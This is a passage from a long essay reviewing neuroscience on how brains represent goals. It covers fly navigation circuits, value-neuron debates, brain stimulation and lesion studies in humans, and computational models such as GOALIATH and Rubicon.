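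### Goals that take several steps

Most human goals take many steps, unlike pulling a lever. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained mice to collect water from four places on a three-by-three grid, repeatedly and in a fixed order. They then changed the four places, up to 40 times. Experienced mice learned the repeating pattern as well as the places. On the first round with a new set, a mouse that had found water at the fourth place often took the shortest route back to the first, though it had not yet made that journey in that set.

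In the medial frontal cortex of seven mice, 74 per cent of the recorded neurons responded to how far the mouse had progressed towards its next drink. One neuron might fire soon after the mouse set off, another halfway there and another just before it arrived. The pattern stretched or shrank to fit the length of the route, and was not explained by the mouse's speed, the time elapsed or the distance covered. The same neuron fires halfway to any goal, so this progress signal does not identify which goal the mouse is pursuing.

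Some neurons also preferred one stage of the round, such as the journey to the second drink. When the mice returned to the same four places in a later session, 78 per cent of these neurons kept their preference. With new places, only 24 per cent did, about the proportion expected by chance, so the recordings gave no evidence of neurons that always stood for the second drink.

El-Gaby and colleagues found that many of these neurons still fired at a fixed point in the round after one particular step, such as drinking in a certain corner, whatever the mouse did in between. Together, these neurons hold a record of the past round and, because the round repeats, of where the mouse has to go next. A neuron's activity at its own point in the round, but not at other points, helped predict whether the mouse would return to that neuron's step, often many seconds later, even after the researchers had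 accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds. This partly weakens the objection from shifting codes, because what a neuron signals about the stage of the task can change completely between tasks while its relation to the animal's behaviour stays the same.

A signal that grows over a series of trials might also just count the trials or respond to an approaching reward. *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences* (2016) recorded 155 neurons in the amygdala, a structure better known for its role in emotion, both when monkeys chose freely and when they followed instructions. Most of the neurons that tracked progress did so only in free choice, when the monkeys had set the sequence themselves. A signal that only counted trials should have appeared in both conditions.

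An animal can follow a practised sequence without working out what a choice will lead to. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such planning in two macaques. A monkey first chose between two pictures, A and B. Each picture led to its own second screen on 70 per cent of trials and to the other picture's screen on the rest. The monkey then made another choice, which earned a large juice reward, a small one or none, and the amounts changed every few trials.

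Suppose the monkey picks A, lands by chance on the screen that B usually leads to, and gets a large reward there. A "model-free" learner, which only strengthens whatever it did before a reward, will pick A again. A "model-based" learner, which uses knowledge of how the screens are connected, will pick B because B is more likely to lead back to that screen. The monkeys' choices reflected both kinds of learning, but mostly the model-based kind. This knowledge of what leads to what is close to what Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion requires.

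The researchers recorded 661 neurons in four brain regions. Signs of planning were strongest in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. When the monkey made a new choice, neurons there combined the three things a planner needs: the previous choice, the screen it had led to and the reward that followed. Thirty per cent of the neurons there encoded the value a planner would give a picture but not the value a model-free learner would give it, and 18 per cent encoded both. In the caudate, part of the striatum, neurons normally responded more positively to the value of the picture the monkey had chosen. After a rare transition, when the monkey reached the screen that usually followed the rejected picture, they responded more positively to the value of the rejected picture instead.

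Miranda and colleagues warn that a sophisticated model-free learner could produce similar signals. For example, it could learn that the task has two hidden conditions, one in which A tends to bring a reward and one in which B does, and then form a separate habit for each. The monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings began, so they would have had time to do this.

### The dispute over value neurons

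The planning signals in the macaques were signals of value, meaning how much reward the monkey could expect from a choice. Many neuroscientists think that the brain makes choices by assigning each option a value on a single scale, a common currency for juice, money, effort and everything else. They have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In the standard experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. The experimenters infer from its choices how much it values each juice, then look for neurons whose firing follows those values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) summarises the findings in monkeys. Some neurons track the value of one juice on offer, some track which juice the monkey chooses, and some track the value of the chosen juice.

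Other findings fit the theory. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to the smell of a juice, but less so once the animal has drunk its fill of it. This resembles a devaluation test carried out on single cells. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that in people, the same few regions appear to track the value of money, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, though it also questions whether there is a common currency for value at all.

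Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept the correlations but doubt that the neurons encode value. Their most basic objection is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it, including attention, arousal, the planned movement and the vigour of the response. Without a measure of value that is independent of preference, nobody can show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference. Hommel made much the same objection about goals that researchers infer from behaviour and then use to explain that behaviour.

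Many of the responses also depend on which other rewards are available. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. If the neurons encoded value on a common scale, their response to a reward should not depend on the alternative. Supporters of the common-scale view can say that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to the available options, but Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the neurons reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values compared.

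A third possibility is that the neurons merely identify the options. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, while some fire more for better options and others fire less. When an experiment has only three or four options, the firing rates of some neurons that distinguish them will match the order of their value by chance. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, in a combination the monkey has never seen, should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They did not know of anyone who had run this test.

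They also describe how an animal could choose well without values, by learning a policy directly. An action becomes more likely when its result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. If four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice, the animal may end up always performing the third. Its tendencies would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and nobody could work out from them what the other actions are worth. An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. People learned which option was better in each of two pairs, one that sometimes brought rewards and one that sometimes brought punishments. When they later chose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair, they tended to take the one that brought punishments. They seem to have learned which option to prefer within each pair, but not what any option was worth.

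Supporters of value neurons rely partly on experiments that interfere with the brain. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation as proof that the offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices, and *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that the region also helps compare values. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that damaging or silencing the region has had conflicting effects on choice, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from silencing its inner part. Even the successful stimulation experiments don't quite answer Hayden and Niv, because stimulating neurons that encoded preferences or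 the identity of the options could also change choices.

Supporters have a better reply, which is that people can compare very different things. Someone choosing a flat can compare rents and then floor areas without combining the two. The flavours of an apple and an orange share no scale like rent or floor area, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them without judging how good each one is. Hayden and Niv concede that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but deny that it usually does.

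Devaluation experiments limit their alternative, because a learned policy alone cannot explain why moderately trained rats stop pressing the lever for the devalued food. But the rats need to know only which food the lever brings and whether they still want it, and neither requires a common scale of value. The brain can therefore represent a goal without value neurons. Value neurons would also not be enough for a goal, because if a person liked an apple and an orange equally, a pure value signal would be the same for both and could not direct the hand to one of them.

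## What brain damage and brain stimulation do to goals

A recording doesn't rule out that something else, such as attention, caused both the goal signal and the behaviour. An experimenter can rule that out by changing only the signal. But an intervention can change behaviour without changing the goal. Cutting the nerves to the woman's arm would stop her reaching for the cup, but she would still want the drink. The test for a dedicated goal state is whether changing it gives her a different goal and leaves her other abilities intact.

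### Moving a fly's goal with light

Fruit flies have come closest to passing this test. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held each fly in place on a small ball floating on air. As the fly walked, it turned the ball, and a blue bar on the surrounding screen shifted as a distant landmark like the sun would. Warm, hungry flies in this set-up often walk for hundreds of body lengths in one seemingly arbitrary direction.

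The experimenters studied two groups of neurons in the central complex, the region that Beetz and colleagues recorded in butterflies. In each group, a "bump" of high activity moves from cell to cell. In the compass neurons, called EPG, the bump follows the fly's heading. The other group, FC2, lies in a part of the region called the fan-shaped body. To find out what the FC2 bump follows, the experimenters suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if something had spun the fly round. They analysed the trials in which the fly then turned back to its old heading, since its goal had presumably stayed the same. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees on average, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was.

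The researchers then moved the FC2 bump directly. In 16 flies, the FC2 neurons carried a protein that made them fire in response to light. A laser activated these neurons at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width represents a full circle of directions, so switching between the two places should change the fly's goal by about 180 degrees. The headings the flies adopted for the two places differed by 166 degrees on average. In ten control flies without the protein, the laser had no measurable effect on FC2 activity, and the headings for the two places overlapped more.

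The laser made the flies settle on a heading and keep to it, which requires turning left or right depending on which side of the heading a fly is facing. Flies that started further from the predicted heading took longer to reach it, and flies walked faster once they faced it. Those that were standing still when the laser came on were slower to reach it, or less likely to. Stimulating steering neurons further along the circuit usually only made the fly turn towards the stimulated side.

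This experiment showed that moving the bump is enough to change a fly's course, but not that flies need FC2 neurons in ordinary life. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do. Flies walked in darkness through a virtual corridor of air that smelled of cider vinegar, following one edge by repeatedly leaving the smell and coming back. Some wandered through clean air for tens of seconds before returning by a more direct route than they had taken out. In the six flies recorded, the FC2 bump began pointing towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. When the experimenters silenced the FC2 neurons, flies were worse at getting back.

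### How the fly compares its goal with its heading

A direction to aim for is of no use to the fly until something converts it into a left or right turn. Neurons called PFL3 do this. The fly has 24 of them, in twelve pairs, and each pair has one neuron that promotes left turns and one that promotes right turns. Each neuron receives information about both the heading and the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues model its firing rate as

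f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the fly's heading and G is its goal. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and the goal to which that neuron responds most, d is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input, and f converts the total into a firing rate.

Suppose the goal is north (0 degrees) and the fly faces east (90 degrees, counting clockwise), so it should turn left. In the pair that responds most to a northern goal, the left-turn neuron responds most to a heading roughly 70 degrees clockwise of north, and the right-turn neuron to one roughly 70 degrees anticlockwise. The left-turn neuron's heading input is cos(90° − 70°), or 0.94, and the right-turn neuron's is cos(90° + 70°), or −0.94. Their goal inputs are equal, so the left-turn neuron fires more and the fly turns towards north. Once it faces north, both heading inputs are cos 70°, or 0.34, so it stops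 turning.

The other eleven pairs are tuned to other goals. If every neuron just added its two inputs, the pairs would cancel one another out and the fly would get no signal to turn. But the function f gets steeper as the input grows, so a strong goal input magnifies the difference between the two neurons in a pair. So when the goal is north, the pairs tuned to north or nearby directions have the most influence. If the goal changed to south while the fly still faced east, the pairs tuned to south would have the most influence instead. In those pairs the right-turn neuron would have the stronger heading input, so the fly would turn right.

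The two sides also balance when the fly faces directly away from its goal. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the wiring, predicts that this balance is unstable, so a small deviation either way should make the fly turn toward its goal. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024), which studied another group of cells, PFL2, alongside PFL3, suggests that PFL2 activity makes a fly turn faster and walk more slowly when it is far off course.

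Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one of six directions, and the flies walked into the wind. When the wind stopped, normal flies often kept walking in the same direction with only the bar to guide them. Blocking the output of about ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons reduced the number of directions a fly could remember and hold by an average of 0.55 to 1.33, depending on the experiment. This is roughly what the model predicts for blocking that many neurons. The flies still walked into the wind while it was blowing, so they could still steer.

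### What makes a neuron's goal "north"

*A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) shows that an FC2 neuron's goal direction depends on which steering neurons it drives and which compass neurons send input to those steering neurons. Activating an FC2 neuron engages certain left-turn and right-turn neurons, and the animal turns until the two sides balance. The neuron's goal direction is the heading at which they balance, so the neuron does not stand for north in the way that a label on a map does.

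Mitchell and Webb tested this in simulations. When they gave the goal neurons directions 180 degrees from those implied by the wiring, the simulated animal still followed changes in its goal, but with a large offset. Regular wiring was less important. An irregular circuit with four compass neurons, five steering neurons and three goal neurons could also follow a changing goal, although it turned in steps when the goal changed slowly.

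An insect's compass can also shift relative to the world, so the same goal activity could send the insect north one time and west another. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that stimulating the same part of the fan-shaped body made different flies adopt different angles to the bar, because each fly's compass has its own alignment.

Nobody could therefore tell where a fly is going from its FC2 neurons alone. Their activity stands for a direction only because of how the rest of the circuit uses it. The goal isn't only in the observer's head, though, since moving the bump changes the fly's course by a predictable amount. Even a simple goal signal, then, has no fixed meaning apart from the cells that receive it. So it may be less of a problem for goal representations than it seems that the volunteer RD's parietal neurons responded differently to a video when his task changed.

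The FC2 bump may not be where the fly stores its goal either. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and they suggest that the memory could be stored in the strength of connections to the FC2 neurons. The memory can last a long time. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), Weisman, Mohren and colleagues kept 26 flies walking on balls for seven to ten days. Many kept roughly to one direction for days, corrected course when the experimenters moved the bar, and returned to the same direction after twelve hours in darkness. One ended up 264 metres from its virtual starting point.

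### From a fly's heading to a person's goals

These experiments support the strongest reading of "neural basis", but only for one kind of goal in one kind of animal. The FC2 bump is a separable state, and moving it changes what the fly pursues without impairing its walking or sight. Anyone who holds that no brain state could properly be called a "goal" has to explain why this one doesn't count. They might reply that a heading, like a thermostat's setting, is a goal only in a weak sense.

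The experiment with the vinegar smell partly answers this, because the stored direction led back to something that attracted the flies. But the flies seem to have stored only the direction of the smell, not its distance. When the experimenters removed the smell while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres, instead of searching around the place where it had last met the smell. None of these experiments tested whether a fly would stop following the stored direction if the smell no longer attracted it, as a rat stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

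Human goals also raise a problem that does not arise for the fly. The fly's heading and goal are both angles, so the difference between them gives the turn it needs. The woman at the table and the drink she wants have no such common scale. She could get the drink by reaching, asking someone to pass the cup or walking to the kitchen, and she could not choose between these by anything like subtraction. The fly is therefore reasonable evidence about how people might keep to a direction while walking, especially since rats and bats also have neurons that respond to the direction of a goal. It is much weaker evidence about goals such as a career, where it shows only that a brain can contain the right sort of state and what an experiment would have to do to find one. Researchers have made a comparable intervention in an artificial neural network that solves mazes, changing its internal activity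 to send it to a different place.

### Urges that surgeons can evoke

No one can use light to control one type of neuron throughout a region of a healthy person's brain. The closest human experiments take place during treatment for tumours or epilepsy, when surgeons pass small currents through the brain to learn what each area does. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave them a strong desire to move a hand, an arm, a foot or their lips, but they didn't move. As Yong (2009) recounts in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, they used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, and one said he wanted to lick his lips. With a stronger current, patients believed they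 had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed they had not.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their limbs or mouths without noticing. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow but told the surgeons he had felt nothing. Feeling an intention to move and actually moving therefore depend on at least partly different brain areas, and electrical stimulation can produce either one without the other.

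Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) had earlier found that stimulating a third region, the supplementary motor area, produced an urge to move that felt as if it came from outside the patient's own will. More current at the same place could produce the movement itself. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, takes this as a sign that the urge is part of the real preparation for action. He also warns against concluding from Desmurget's patients that conscious intentions do nothing, because an artificial current might evoke the experience of an intention without sending on the signal that would normally follow it. Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, report that stimulating a different part of the parietal cortex stopped patients from making voluntary hand movements, which suggests that this cortex can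 also inhibit actions.

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated intention from movement without stimulating the brain. They worked with a paralysed man whose implant detected his attempt to close his hand and then stimulated his arm muscles to close it. The experimenters could close his hand when he had not intended it, or disconnect the muscles when he had. Neurons in his motor cortex still responded when he intended a movement that did not follow. He also watched a clock and reported when each intention began, and he placed it about 200 milliseconds earlier when the movement did not follow than when it did. People's reports of their intentions may therefore depend partly on what happens afterwards, which is a reason to be cautious about surgical patients' reports too.

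The urges that Desmurget's patients described fall short of goals. They were specific, such as an urge to lick the lips, and the patients experienced them as their own, but nothing in the reports suggests that the urges organised their behaviour. A man whose goal is to wet his lips will use his tongue, or perhaps ask for a damp cloth if he can't, and will stop wanting to once they are wet. The surgeons did not test for any of this, and the patients did not make the movements they said they wanted to make. The fly with the displaced bump, by contrast, corrects its course from any starting point, though nobody knows whether it feels anything. If a goal is a future state that a system is disposed to bring about, the case for attributing one is stronger for the fly than for the patients.

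Stimulation can also produce behaviour organised around an outcome. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that could press a lever to stimulate a bundle of fibres in their own brains. To reach the lever they ran uphill over hurdles or crossed an electrified grid, and some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they collapsed. The current gave the rats something to pursue, but their own brains had to learn where to get it and sustain the effort, unlike in the fly, where the laser planted the goal.

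### Determination with nothing to be determined about

Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2013) stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in two men with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect* (Yong, 2013) reports that the first man's heart beat faster and his chest tightened. He felt as if he were heading into a storm and had to get through it, and described the feeling as positive, an urge to "push harder". The second man felt that something bad was about to happen and that he had to fight his way through. These feelings were broader than an urge to move, and both men had them whenever the current was on and never when the team only pretended to stimulate. Stimulation five millimetres away did not have the same effect.

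The sham trials make it unlikely that the men were only saying what their doctors expected, but there were only two patients. A later study, *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, collected reports from 63 people after stimulation at 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and a neighbouring region, and discarded any reports it could not reproduce. Such research requires surgery, so it is limited to people with epilepsy or another brain disorder, whose brains may not be typical.

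The current seems to have made Parvizi's patients ready to persist, and the men then described this feeling by imagining something that would call for persistence, such as driving through a storm. If so, the effort that people put into a goal is partly separate from whatever specifies the goal. Damage to the region in animals also suggests this. Yong mentions rodents that lost their anterior cingulate cortex and then gave up more easily when they had to climb over a barrier to reach food. Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) links the region to a wider "salience network", which its proponents think responds to whatever matters to a person at the time. Because this network responds to pain, thirst, embarrassment and mental effort, it is unlikely to be where any particular goal is stored.

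Stroke patients provide further evidence about the same region. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) reports electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 68 people with frontal lobe damage while they played a guessing game. About a third of a second after the game shows whether a guess was right, the brain normally responds differently to success and failure. In the six patients with damage to the right anterior cingulate cortex, the difference averaged 0.05 microvolts, compared with 0.81 in the other 62. The region seems to be needed for that response, but damage on the left had no detectable effect, perhaps because too few patients had it. The study located a signal that follows success, but it did not locate the goal itself or show that the six patients pursued their goals any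 less.

### Knowing, wanting and doing

Brain damage can separate abilities that everyday explanations treat as one. Reber and colleagues (2017) gave a devaluation test to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes (described in Manohar and Akam, 2017, *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*). The participants learned to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savoury one, and then ate as much as they could of one of them. Afterwards, healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage pressed less often for the food they had filled up on. The six patients rated that food as less desirable, as the others did, but chose it as often as before.

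Two common objections to human devaluation tests are weaker here. The ratings suggest that the patients had gone off the food, and the experimenters had told everyone that after the session they would have to eat whatever they had earned, which gave them a reason not to press for food they did not want. However, the machines kept delivering food during the test, so participants could have learned then to avoid the unwanted food. Manohar and Akam point out that the patients may therefore have a general difficulty in changing their behaviour. Earlier studies found that people with similar damage are slow to adjust when the rewarded option changes.

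On either interpretation, the patients could report a preference that did not guide what they did. Folk psychology explains both the report and the choice by a single desire. When someone says that she has had enough crisps and then stops eating them, the same state is supposed to cause both. In these patients, the reports did not match the choices, so either the word "desire" refers to more than one brain state, or it refers to one state that affects reports and choices through separate pathways. The experiment doesn't show which is true, and neither would mean that desires do not exist.

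Experiments on monkeys indicate that the deficit depends on which part of the frontal lobe is damaged. In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, monkeys with damage to the underside of the frontal lobe adjusted their choices less than normal when a food lost its value. Monkeys with damage further to the side adjusted normally but had trouble applying a strategy. The groups were small, but the result fits the prediction of Verschure and colleagues that damage in different places should impair the pursuit of goals in different ways.

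People with frontal damage may also fail to follow a rule that they can state. The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues called this goal neglect, defined as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". In their original test, people read out letters from one side of a rapidly changing display, and a plus or minus sign partway through indicated which side to read next. Some ignored the sign, although they could correctly repeat the instruction about it. According to *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, the problem appears in everyday tasks with several parts, such as cooking a meal, and can leave people dependent on others even when their general intelligence is intact.

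People with goal neglect can say what they are supposed to do, so they have an internal state that represents it. But that state doesn't guide their actions, so it isn't a goal representation in the sense that matters here. If someone decoded the instruction from a patient's brain activity and concluded that the patient was trying to follow it, they would be wrong.

Duncan explains goal neglect by proposing that people have to turn instructions into a "task model", which holds everything they need for the task but has limited room. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* explains that when instructions are complicated, the model can lose some parts or give them too little weight, particularly in people who score low on tests of reasoning with new problems. This would explain why people without brain damage also show goal neglect, as *Inattention, Working Memory,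 and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* reports. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* considers a different explanation, in which the processes that select goals have poor access to what the person knows about outcomes and their value. Goal neglect and the failure of Reber's patients would then be examples of the same fault. Both explanations could be right, because one patient could lose an instruction when the task model runs out of room, while another could lose it because those processes have poor access to its value.

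In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilisation behaviour, in which people with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever is in front of them. When he handed some of his patients a pair of glasses, they put them on over the pair they were already wearing. The movements were skilled and complete, and anyone who saw only the patient's hands would have said that the patient wanted to see better.

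A milder form of this is familiar to most people. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay a bill, sees the browser icon and starts answering emails. Both cases suggest that a familiar object can set off a long, orderly sequence of actions without the goal that usually prompts it. But some of Lhermitte's patients said they had thought he wanted them to use the objects, in which case they did have the goal of doing what he wanted. Tim Shallice and colleagues later described a case that is harder to explain this way, because the patient was supposed to be doing something else when he used nearby objects that nobody had offered him.

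Abulia is almost the opposite condition. People with abulia can move, speak and understand, but they start very little on their own and may take a long time to answer a question. In the most severe form, akinetic mutism, they barely move or speak. The damage is often on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in or near the region that Parvizi stimulated, or in deep brain structures connected to it. Quanta Magazine describes a related loss of drive in some people with frontotemporal dementia, who stop pursuing even their favourite hobbies. Because abulia affects nearly everything a person does, it is better evidence for a general source of drive than for separate states that each represent one goal.

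It is hard to tell whether someone with abulia has lost their goals or still has them but cannot act on them. Suppose a patient sits beside a full cup for hours without touching it, but drinks when a nurse puts it in her hand. She may have wanted the drink all along and needed help to begin, or the cup may have triggered the drinking, as the glasses did with Lhermitte's patients. The nurse could learn more by offering the cup again after the patient had drunk all she wanted. If the patient refused it, her wish for a drink was probably guiding her the first time.

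## Models of how a brain could pursue goals

Many theories are vague about what a goal does in a working brain. Researchers need to know this to tell whether a patient with abulia has lost her goals or only the ability to act on them. Hommel complains that some computer models of action treat a goal as a switch that somehow "knows" when to turn on the right behaviour. His own theory, GOALIATH, and a rival model by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly are attempts to describe the mechanism. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, instead has a theory about where the brain gets its goals.

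### Movements that compete to match a wish

GOALIATH begins with the example of someone who grasps a cup for the first time, by accident. Her motor commands are still active when she sees and feels the result, so her brain links them to codes for "grasp" and "cup". Hommel calls this linked set an event file. The link also works in reverse, so activating those codes will now activate the movement, and she can grasp a cup on purpose. On this view, babies discover what they can aim for by moving about, rather than being born with goals that they are too clumsy to reach.

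Event files account for two of the three findings that led Hommel to expect something goal-like in the brain. One is that people anticipate the results of their actions, starting a movement sooner if its expected result matches the movement in position or meaning. In one brain-imaging study, areas that respond to faces or houses were active before movements that brought up a picture of a face or a house. Hommel concedes that such activity could be a by-product. The other finding is that people react to their errors. Someone who presses the wrong key will often press the right one immediately, without being told. Hommel suggests that the code for the expected result stays active during the movement, and that the brain compares it with what the person then perceives.

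But if thinking of a result sets off the action, it is hard to see why people ever hold back. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, a review of research on this link, gives the example that a reminder of chocolate cake does not send everyone to the bakery. To explain his remaining finding, that people behave differently in the same situation, Hommel adds selection criteria, which are active codes for features that the result should have, such as "edible" or "fast". Each criterion boosts every event file that contains the same feature. The files compete, and the best match usually wins and controls the movement.

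Hommel's example is a right-handed person who could grasp a cup with her right hand, her left hand or her right foot, and who wants to do it quickly, easily and without mishap. He gives no numbers or formula, so the scores below are invented, and adding them up is the simplest rule that could apply. Suppose the cup is on her left, so that her left hand can reach it sooner and with less effort, but her right hand is less likely to spill it.

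| Event file | Speed | Low effort | Accuracy | Total with equal weights | Total with accuracy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Left hand | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Right foot | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the left hand wins narrowly. If the cup is full of hot tea, accuracy matters more, and giving it double weight makes the right hand win. The event files and the cup's position are the same in both cases. If her only criterion were to grasp something, all three files would match it equally well and the choice between them would be random. Hommel therefore predicts that people's actions will vary more when their aims are vaguer.

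The criteria can come from hunger, from long-standing needs such as a need for company, or from an experimenter's instructions. In Hommel's theory, they all work the same way and differ mainly in strength and duration. He imagines a woman torn between cooking a meal and joining her friends at the cinema, who finally invites the friends to dinner. It is unclear whether she now has one goal or two, and Hommel concludes that it makes little sense to count. What people call her goal is a "patchwork" of criteria, some of which may conflict, so no single state in her brain is the goal.

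This would change how psychologists interpret some of their experiments. When a participant looks at a distracting shape, psychologists usually call it a failure of control. Hommel thinks that curiosity is another criterion, which the instructions did not switch off. He cites experiments in which distracting information affected people much less once it was no longer uncertain.

Hommel also rejects the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits, because he thinks the same competition produces both. The overtrained rats that keep pressing for food they dislike are hard for his theory to explain. He could reply that practice has made pressing easy and tied it closely to the surroundings, and that this outweighs the food's lost appeal. But if the weights can be adjusted freely, his theory could explain any result, which would make it as circular as the theories he criticises. To avoid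 this, researchers would need to measure the weights separately, for example by the hours since the last meal.

He admits that this is a problem for acquired needs. Saying that someone works hard because she has a strong need for achievement only renames her behaviour. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) similarly urges psychologists to open the "black box" of motivation. *Beyond reductionism* (Sheldon and Ryan, 2025) replies that a purely computational approach cannot explain what energises human behaviour, and that psychology needs higher-order concepts to explain it.

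### Choosing a goal and then holding on to it

In Hommel's theory, the competition never quite ends. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that the brain largely suspends the competition once it has chosen a goal. While selecting a goal, people weigh costs and benefits carefully. Once they have committed to one, what they find rewarding depends mainly on their progress towards it. This could explain why someone puts off her taxes for weeks and then finds them not so bad once she has started, or chooses a film carefully and then watches it to the end even though it is terrible. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had drawn the same distinction in 1987, comparing commitment to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon.

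O'Reilly (2020), in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, divides an active goal into three parts and assigns each to a different frontal region. The orbitofrontal cortex holds the outcome, such as a drink. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the plan, such as reaching for the cup. The anterior cingulate cortex weighs the value of the outcome against the effort and uncertainty of the plan. These regions influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits together reasonably well.

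The basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, then let the combination through or block it, depending on what they have learned from past results. If they block it, the frontal regions try another. If they let it through, the frontal regions keep all three parts active so the plan can guide movement and the brain can compare progress with what it expected. O'Reilly argues that the brain has to evaluate one plan at a time. If two were active and the cingulate cortex registered high effort, the brain couldn't tell which plan the effort belonged to.

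O'Reilly and his colleagues built a simulated rat called Emery to test the idea. Emery lived in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places, and on each run it was short of two things, such as water and vitamins. Any of the places could hold something bad, like rotten meat. The simulated frontal areas settled on a target and kept it active until Emery got there, while signs of progress triggered simulated dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward. The simulation shows that such a mechanism can choose a goal and pursue it, but it can't show that real rats have this mechanism.

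Evidence from brain damage partly supports the model. Reber's patients kept choosing a food they said they no longer wanted, and their damage was in or near the region that represents outcomes in O'Reilly's model. The model also avoids part of Hayden and Niv's objection to value neurons, because its orbitofrontal cortex represents a particular outcome and not just an amount of value. But the anterior cingulate cortex still has to compare a drink with the effort of getting it, so the problem of a common scale now arises there.

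O'Reilly and colleagues claimed in 2014 that the notion of an active goal is "completely unambiguous in the brain". But recordings show that single neurons in all three regions respond to outcomes, plans and costs. O'Reilly accepts this, but points out that the regions differ more clearly when researchers look at many neurons together.

The theory's definition of an active goal has also narrowed. In the 2014 version, a goal could stay active for hours or perhaps a few days, and a person could have several at once. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, an online account of the model, describes a single active goal that typically lasts for seconds or minutes. Longer projects stay in the background and influence which step comes next. The woman's drink would count as an active goal, but her career would not. The model keeps the everyday idea that people pursue one goal at a time,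 but its active goals exclude most of what people would list if asked about their goals.

### Why people are slow to give up

People often persist with a goal when they could do better by switching. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice after learning the requirements. They had not yet invested anything in either goal, so the usual explanation for persistence, that people hate to waste past investment, does not account for this.

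Holton and her co-authors think such stubbornness is often useful. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop and ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. She is also less likely to give in to a takeaway on her way home. A goal can also supply motivation that its original purpose does not. People may play football for exercise or company, but once the game has started they want to score, which gives them a much clearer idea of where to run. But they may also keep playing when the game no longer gives them exercise or company.

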